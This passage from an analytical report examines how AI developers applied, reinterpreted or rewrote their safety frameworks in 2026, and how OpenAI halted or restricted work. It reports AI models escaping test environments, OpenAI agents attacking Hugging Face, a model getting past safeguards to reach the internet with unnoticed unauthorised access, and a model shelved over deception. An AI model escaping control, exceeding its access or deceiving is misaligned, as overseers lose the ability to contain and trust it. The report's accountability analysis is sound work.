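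This answer is reasonable for cyber offence, because a reader can infer from the Critical rating that Astra would probably fall in the highest tier. It does not work for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess as a separate category. That risk was especially relevant in 2026, after several developers reported that their models had escaped test environments.

OpenAI did not make clear in its reply whether it had rated the models privately. If it did, the dispute is about whether it had to publish the ratings; otherwise, it skipped a step that its own framework prescribes.

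Commercial pressure is a weak explanation for the omission, because adding a few ratings to a system card would hardly delay a launch. Staff may have kept working from the older framework while the legal one had little effect on their routine, which would be ordinary decoupling. OpenAI may also have had a reason to avoid the ratings, since a high tier for loss of control would have required it to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Dated internal assessments could show which explanation is right.

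### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends more time reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

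When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced model for seven days.

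The inference is plausible but unproven. The jump in the score is also less dramatic than it looks, because the baseline is a model without Deep Think's extra reasoning time. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison. Solving abstract puzzles is not dangerous in itself, but a large improvement in reasoning is a good reason to check whether a model has also become better at hacking or biology.

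Google's first answer, that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, is hard to reconcile with its own rule, because an improvement in performance can trigger the evaluations even if the underlying model is unchanged. Its second answer is stronger. Google may have met the requirement without publishing the additional evaluations if it completed them before launch and they covered the risks in its framework.

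### Which kind of failure each case shows

The cases include unapplied, reinterpreted and rewritten rules, but they are not equally well established.

| Case | Type of failure, if the critics are right | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Unapplied: xAI exceeded its own limit | The public documents are enough, unless xAI recorded an exception |
| xAI's June 2026 framework | Rewritten: the numerical limits disappeared | A dated explanation of the change |
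| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reinterpreted: OpenAI read a second condition into the rule | Earlier internal guidance on the rule's meaning |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Unapplied: the system cards contain no ratings | Any ratings that OpenAI made before each launch |
| Google's Deep Think | Reinterpreted: a much better score did not count as a reason for new tests | The dates and contents of Google's additional tests |

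The strongest case concerns a simple number, and the most disputed one concerns a sentence with an unstated condition. Breaches of precise rules are easier to find than breaches of vague ones, so this does not mean that xAI broke its rules more often than its competitors. Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause was more consequential than any rewrite in the table, but no release exposed it.

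### Limits that held at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions to hold back are as important as the disputes, because they delayed the company's most advanced products. All these decisions came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is difficult to tell how much any written rule influenced them.

In August, OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The written threshold is a good explanation for the halt. OpenAI had just said it could not rule out the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. A rule that applied only at launch would have given OpenAI no reason to stop.

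But OpenAI also cited the July incident when it explained the stronger safeguards. The threshold may have determined which work had to stop, and the incident may have made executives more willing to stop it. To judge how much each mattered, we would need to know how OpenAI was planning, before July, to respond to Critical capability.

The restricted release of Astra in September fits the written threshold more closely. OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, and limiting access to a model's hacking abilities responds directly to that danger. The rule was also easier to keep than a ban would have been, because OpenAI could still release the product. In the earlier numerical example, a firm lost $20m by stopping a launch. If a partial release had cost it only $4m and prevented the same $5.5m in harm and expected fines, keeping the rule would have been profitable.

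Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. This time the main cause was clearly an incident. One of the models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. Because the safeguards had failed, continuing to train under them would have been hard to defend, whatever the framework required.

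OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, announced days later, depended more on judgement. Its researchers had raised concerns, and its 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch gave it a written basis for the decision. But the company has not published a level of deception at which it must withhold a model, so outsiders could not tell which standard the model had failed.

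OpenAI's leaders therefore made the final decision, helped by a general rule and under unusual public pressure. The decision was no less valuable as a safety measure, but these circumstances make it harder to predict whether OpenAI would decide the same way in a year with less public pressure and a competitor about to launch.

### The warnings before the incident

Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to messages the newspaper saw. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

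Others had raised concerns about monitoring and about the software OpenAI used for daily safety work. Two employees said the company had dismissed each concern or acted on it too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security reports seriously, had internal channels for raising safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development to strengthen security.

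The emails are good evidence because employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that does not cast doubt on the wording of messages its reporters saw. Pusateri's published remarks do not address the exchange with the two employees.

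The account closely matches the missing-authority explanation. The employees recognised a danger and told the right people, but they could not delay the tests, and the executives who could were concerned about the release date. By autumn, the company had paused training and given up a planned release.

The incident's effect is only roughly comparable with the written policy's, because OpenAI had not yet announced that a model might be Critical when the employees wrote their emails. They were warning about monitoring, and a general requirement for suitable security gave them no specific test to show that the company was falling short. A rule requiring a working monitor on every test of an advanced model might have helped more, because the employees could have pointed to a missing monitor instead of asking executives to share their concern.

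Outside researchers who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had mixed experiences. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security chief first called the lengths the researchers had gone to "pretty sad", then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation said that their report of a flaw exposing ChatGPT users' conversations stalled until they contacted people they knew at OpenAI.

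Other developers have these problems too. The same report notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, called OpenAI's security very bad but added that other AI companies were not much better.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Individual disputes cannot show how well companies keep their promises in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) scored each company's publicly known behavior against a rubric based on the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

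OpenAI scored highest on voluntary commitments, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60% and make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By these scores, companies do not generally ignore such commitments.

The scores are less reassuring about any particular limit, because a company that fulfils most of its commitments can still break the one that would have delayed a profitable product. OpenAI's score also predates all the 2026 disputes. The study relied on public information, so a company that took precautions without describing them could score badly.

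The study found that the commitments often didn't make clear what a company had to do to satisfy them. The White House had also not set up a way to monitor the companies or inform the public about their progress. More than two years later, much of what the companies had done remained uncertain. Commitments that the White House obtained in 2024 to combat image-based sexual abuse avoided some of these weaknesses.

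### Disclosures and official checks

Developers sometimes report their own errors, as Anthropic did when it listed four lapses under its first policy. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier safety tests of how often its models answered harmful requests had used only English requests, though they were meant to cover several languages. It published corrected results and warned readers not to compare them with the old figures. The faulty measurement could have hidden a breach of a limit, though it was not itself a breach.

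AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the account of outside tests in the Grok 4 model card. xAI did not announce the edit or change the card's date. The later card for Grok 4.6 has a change log, which records that xAI corrected the model's MASK result five days after publication.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it is activating the safeguards associated with High capability, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI disclosed enough for readers to challenge it, but anyone who read only the introduction would have missed the problem.

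Official scrutiny is less visible. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Such confidentiality is normal and protects companies from damage by unproven allegations. But it means other developers cannot yet learn from the case whether California would accept an explanation that a company first publishes on launch day.
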